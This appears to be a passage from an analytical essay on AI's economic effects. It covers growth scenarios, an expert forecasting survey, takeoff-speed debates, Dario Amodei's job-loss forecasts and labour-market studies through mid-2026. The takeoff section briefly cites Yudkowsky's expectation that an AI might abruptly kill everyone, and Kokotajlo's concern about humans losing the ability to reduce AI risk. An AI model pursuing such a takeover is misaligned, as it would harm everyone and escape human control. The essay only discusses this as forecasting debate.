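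Without AI, growth would be 2% a year. The extreme scenario is clearly an economic transformation, and the modest one is not. The substantial one probably is, since its growth in the year to 2030 would exceed the 4.7% that the United States reached in 1999, during the dot-com boom. The scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027, so ordinary growth in 2026 is compatible with all three.

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios. They also leave out robotics and some ways AI might speed up its own development, so the model could understate the effects of very rapid progress. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, which is part of Amodei's company, although they state that its views are not necessarily Anthropic's.

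The model can't settle the argument between Amodei and Patel, because *m* reflects adoption as well as ability. Its value for 2026 comes from the tasks people already use Claude for at work. If AI could do a task but hardly anyone uses it for that, the task counts as unaffected by AI, so friction looks like a lack of ability. The value of *d* is also partly a judgement. In a government survey, 18% of firms were using AI in late 2025, but Korinek and colleagues chose a lower figure because those firms use it for only some of their work.

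Suppose AI could help with 28% of tasks, twice the paper's figure. If it still did 1.4% of the work, *d* would be 5% instead of 10%, and friction would explain more of the delay. The productivity formula would give the same result, since it depends only on the gain *a* and the product of *m* and *d*.

### What the experts disagree about

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) separates forecasts of AI capability from forecasts of its economic effects. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, then forecast the American economy assuming each one. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average to complete. It covered 69 economists, 52 people who work in AI companies or AI policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and 401 members of the public.

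In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. An ability counted only if AI could match people's cost and reliability, and respondents were told that adoption might come later. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average. Without assuming any scenario, their median forecast for annual GDP growth was 2.5% for both 2025–29 and 2045–49. Assuming the rapid scenario, it was 3.3% for the first period and 3.5% for the second, while the AI experts forecast 3.7% and 5.3%.

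Low growth in the earlier period is unsurprising, since much of that period would pass before AI reached that level. The later forecast is more surprising because it allows some 15 years for adoption. Economists expected AI to assist with 62% of work hours by 2050 in this scenario, yet they still expected growth far below the 15% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. A delay in adoption therefore can't fully explain the low forecasts, and many economists apparently expect AI to add only moderately to growth even when it is widely used.

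Karger and colleagues also broke down the variation in economists' growth forecasts for 2030. About 84% came from each forecaster's own uncertainty, 16.1% from disagreement about what a given level of AI would do to growth, and 0.3% from disagreement about which level AI would reach. These results are evidence against the economist Tom Cunningham's 2025 argument that people disagree about the economic future mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become.

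The contrast may be weaker than it looks from the numbers. Each scenario combined research, programming, robotics and other abilities, so two economists who both assumed rapid progress may have pictured quite different AI systems, and disagreed about the economy partly for that reason.

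## Economic transformation and the record since 2023

Karger and colleagues could compare forecasts because they asked everyone about the same measures, such as annual GDP growth. When Amodei spoke in 2023 of models that "seriously change how the economy works", he did not specify a measure. In mid-2026, American companies were investing enormous sums in AI, but unemployment was low. Whether AI had transformed the economy therefore depended on whether one looked at investment or unemployment.

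### What would count as a transformation

GDP, the value of everything a country produces, grows when people work more hours or produce more per hour. Productivity growth is only the increase in output per hour. Employment can move differently from both. If output per hour rose by 25% and companies cut hours by a fifth, GDP would stay the same, even though many people might have lost their jobs to AI.

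Investment comes before anyone uses the AI. Building a data centre adds to GDP at once, even if nobody ever does anything useful with the computers inside. A surge in investment is good evidence that companies expect a transformation, but it isn't the transformation itself.

The change also has to be larger than ordinary new technologies bring. American output per hour has grown by a little over 2% a year on average since 1947, and by about 3% a year during the internet boom that began in the mid-1990s. Productivity growth would have to stay clearly above 3% for several years to meet the standard. High unemployment would meet it only if AI caused the rise and the rise lasted, because unemployment also reached 10% after the 2008 financial crisis and briefly almost 15% in the pandemic.

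### Would weaker AI change the economy first?

People who study the risks of AI were debating whether powerful AI would come before economic transformation long before Amodei's interview. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% now. Christiano reasoned that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that is almost as useful, so the economy would already be changing very fast when the most powerful systems arrived. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a summary of the dispute by the blogger Scott Alexander, Christiano still put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

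Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write about the dangers of advanced AI, expected nearly the opposite. In a written debate, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he said he mainly expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until an AI abruptly killed everyone. He argued that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the impact, since chimpanzees have most of what makes up a human brain but don't get a tenth of the way to the Moon.

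Yudkowsky's other reason resembles Amodei's point about friction. He argued that scientists could already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy took up the rest of the time, so an AI that designed one in an hour would save very little time. He expected this to continue until an AI could get around the bureaucracy.

Even steady AI progress can have little visible effect on GDP for a while. *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, divides the economy into a part driven by AI and the rest. Suppose the AI part starts at 1% of the economy and doubles every year, while the rest grows by 2% a year. Total growth is an unremarkable 3% in the first year but 24% in the sixth. If AI develops like this, ordinary GDP growth in 2026 is weak evidence about growth in 2030.

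Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argued in 2020 that GDP is a poor measure of AI progress because growth is a delayed effect of what AI can do. He cared more about when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI, which could happen years before growth speeds up. As a precedent, he pointed out that Europeans ruled most of the Americas by 1700, while world output did not grow much faster until about 1850. He allowed that growth could also speed up first. His argument is a good reason not to infer from slow growth that AI is weak, but half of Amodei's claim is about the economy itself, and GDP is a fair measure for that half.

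The 2023 claim is compatible with all three views. Christiano did not predict that a model at the conversational threshold would double world output, and the weaker AI he had in mind could be far more capable than such a model. Amodei's later forecasts are more informative. He expects the "country of geniuses" within a few years and most of the revenue afterwards. This order, with very powerful AI before rapid growth, is closer to Yudkowsky's than to Christiano's, and both Amodei and Yudkowsky attribute it partly to friction.

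Unlike Yudkowsky, Amodei expects the economy to catch up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, quotes him as suggesting that GDP might grow by 10–20% a year for a sustained period. At 10%, output doubles in a little over seven years, and at 20% in slightly less than four. If the whole world grew at 20%, output would double in four years without ever having doubled in one year, as Christiano predicted, but his reason would still be wrong because the powerful AI would have come first.

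### Amodei's forecasts of job loss

Amodei began to forecast a specific economic effect in May 2025. He said AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2025). He mentioned technology, finance, law and consulting, and accused AI companies and governments of "sugar-coating" what was coming.

The entry-level job losses in this forecast would probably not be enough to cause the unemployment it predicts. If one American worker in ten has an entry-level white-collar job, half of those jobs disappear, and nobody who loses one finds another, unemployment would rise by about five percentage points, from a little over 4% to a little over 9%, still below Amodei's range. For unemployment to reach 20%, AI would also have to displace many experienced or manual workers, or cause a recession.

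The earliest date in the forecast, May 2026, falls within the two to three years that Amodei gave in 2023 for the conversational threshold. If unemployment had reached 10% by then, AI would have transformed the labour market at about the same time as it became able to talk like an educated person. That would have been consistent with the wording of his 2023 answer, but his two reasons suggest a gap between the two events.

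In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Amodei wrote that he suspected powerful AI, technically capable of most or all jobs, would arrive in much less than five years. He allowed one to five years for the effect on entry-level jobs because adoption would take years in some places. This was still his 2023 argument about friction, applied to a much more capable AI. He also now wrote of half of these jobs being "disrupted", a weaker word than Axios had used, since a job can change a great deal without disappearing.

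In the essay, Amodei also answers the objection that past technologies destroyed jobs without causing lasting unemployment. Most Americans once worked on farms, and their descendants found work in factories and offices. Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against this happening again. He argues that AI is improving faster than workers can retrain, and that it affects so many kinds of office work at once that someone who loses one job may find AI can do the next one too. He expects AI to replace less able workers first and then more able ones, and he expects developers to fix its remaining weaknesses quickly.

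He also considered whether comparative advantage, this time in the economists' sense, would protect people's jobs. He replied that if AI is thousands of times more productive than people, even tiny transaction costs could make trading with them not worthwhile, and that wages could be very low even if it were. That is reasonable for a system that capable, but it doesn't apply to the models of 2026, which still needed people to check much of their work.

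By May 2026, Amodei seemed more optimistic. Lichtenberg (2026), in the Fortune report *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, presented him as changing the narrative. Amodei repeated his point that when AI does 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill people's time. Lichtenberg connected this to the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who noticed that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. If AI makes legal advice much cheaper, people may likewise buy so much more of it that lawyers keep their jobs.

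A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei (2026) again expressed concern about "significant enduring job loss" (quoted in Business Today, 2026), which he thought might be an intrinsic property of a technology that replicates human thinking so broadly. He also wrote that companies should try to prevent it. Anthropic's *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026), released with the essay, accepts that the technology may unavoidably displace some workers but does not accept that anyone can tell how many. Anthropic considered the pace of both capabilities and diffusion uncertain, so it made separate recommendations for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and an unprecedented level.

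These changes of emphasis are smaller than they look, because the January essay already contained both the point about the remaining 10% and the warning about unemployment. Amodei seems to think that people benefit while AI does most of a job and lose out once it can do all of it. This view is coherent and fits the 2023 claim well, because it gives another reason why a capable model might not reduce employment at first. But it does not specify when the second stage begins, and a forecast that includes both stages is harder to test.

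### Building data centres and using AI

Some of AI's effect on American output comes from building data centres. Amodei wrote in the January essay that AI data centres already accounted for a substantial fraction of the country's economic growth. The spending adds less to GDP than its total because some of it goes to imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre and $70 million of that pays for foreign chips and equipment, American GDP rises by only $30 million. The spending could also fall quickly if investors lost confidence.

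The economic effect of using AI seems small so far. The values Korinek and colleagues chose for mid-2026 imply a productivity gain of only about 0.4%, far too little to count as a transformation.

Official productivity statistics can understate what companies are gaining from AI. Companies pay for training and reorganisation before they see the benefits, so a useful technology can hold measured productivity down for a few years. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this the productivity J-curve. It might happen with AI, but productivity growth would also be weak if AI were not helping much, so we can't tell which is true from the statistics alone.

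### Who lost jobs, and who never got one

The evidence of an effect on jobs is a little stronger, mainly for young people. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University studied payroll records of millions of American workers in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025). They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The declines were concentrated where people use AI to automate work rather than to assist with it.

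Part of the 13% relative decline can come from job growth in other groups, so it does not mean that 13% of these young people lost their jobs. The sharp rise in interest rates in 2022 and technology companies' excessive hiring during the pandemic could also have contributed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues partly addressed these explanations by comparing workers within the same company, since a company in trouble should cut back on exposed and unexposed workers alike. But a company that has hired too many programmers may stop recruiting junior ones in particular, and this comparison would not rule that out.

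In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found that chatbots had no significant effect on pay or hours in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI and linked the answers to official records. The results were precise enough to rule out average effects larger than 1%. Workers reported saving about 3% of their time. Danish employers can dismiss people fairly easily, so strict job protection is not an obvious explanation. However, the data ended in 2024, before AI agents were very useful, and an average across all workers could hide a fall in the hiring of the youngest.

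In *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026), Maxim Massenkoff and Peter McCrory, economists at Anthropic, measured workers' exposure to AI partly by which tasks people actually use Claude for. They found that unemployment among highly exposed workers had not risen systematically since late 2022. But workers aged 22 to 25 had become about 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation, a result that was barely statistically significant.

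These findings can be reconciled. Official statistics assign unemployed people to the occupation of their last job, so a comparison of unemployment between exposed and unexposed occupations leaves out graduates who have never had a job. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed. Unemployment among exposed workers can therefore stay low while fewer people enter their occupations. Companies would probably begin cutting entry-level jobs in this way, by hiring fewer people.

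### Did McCrory show that Amodei was wrong?

In July 2026 McCrory, by then Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay on 18 months of the company's research. He saw no significant effect of AI on the American labour market so far. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*, treated this as a rebuttal of Amodei's warnings. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, there were roughly as many job openings as unemployed people, and employment among people of prime working age was near its highest level in decades. Newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose jobs include many tasks that people automate with Claude.

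McCrory's explanation was that AI remains "stubbornly jagged". Claude does not handle all the tasks of any single job in O*NET, the Labor Department's catalogue of occupations. People who know a subject well also get better results from Claude and recover better from its mistakes. The O*NET point is weaker than it sounds, because a company can need far fewer people long before AI does all of their tasks. The evidence about expertise is more persuasive, since an AI that simply replaced workers would depend less on what its user knows.

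This is good evidence that AI was not yet replacing office workers on a large scale in mid-2026. Lichtenberg argued that it is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's description of AI as a "general labor substitute for humans". But Amodei was mainly describing what more powerful systems would do. His forecast ran from May 2026 to May 2030, so the June figures came one month after its earliest date. They show that the fastest version of the forecast failed, but not that the rest of it was wrong. They also support what he said in 2023, because models that could converse like an educated person had been in wide use for some time without raising unemployment.

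The two men disagree about the near future. McCrory did not expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably by July 2027. Amodei thought in early 2026 that powerful AI could be a year or two away, and did not rule out large job losses soon after. If McCrory is right, unemployment would have to rise by almost six percentage points in less than three years after that date for Amodei's lower figure to come true. American unemployment rose almost that much in less than two years, from 5% at the end of 2007 to 10% in October 2009, but a financial crisis caused that rise, and no new technology has caused a similar one.
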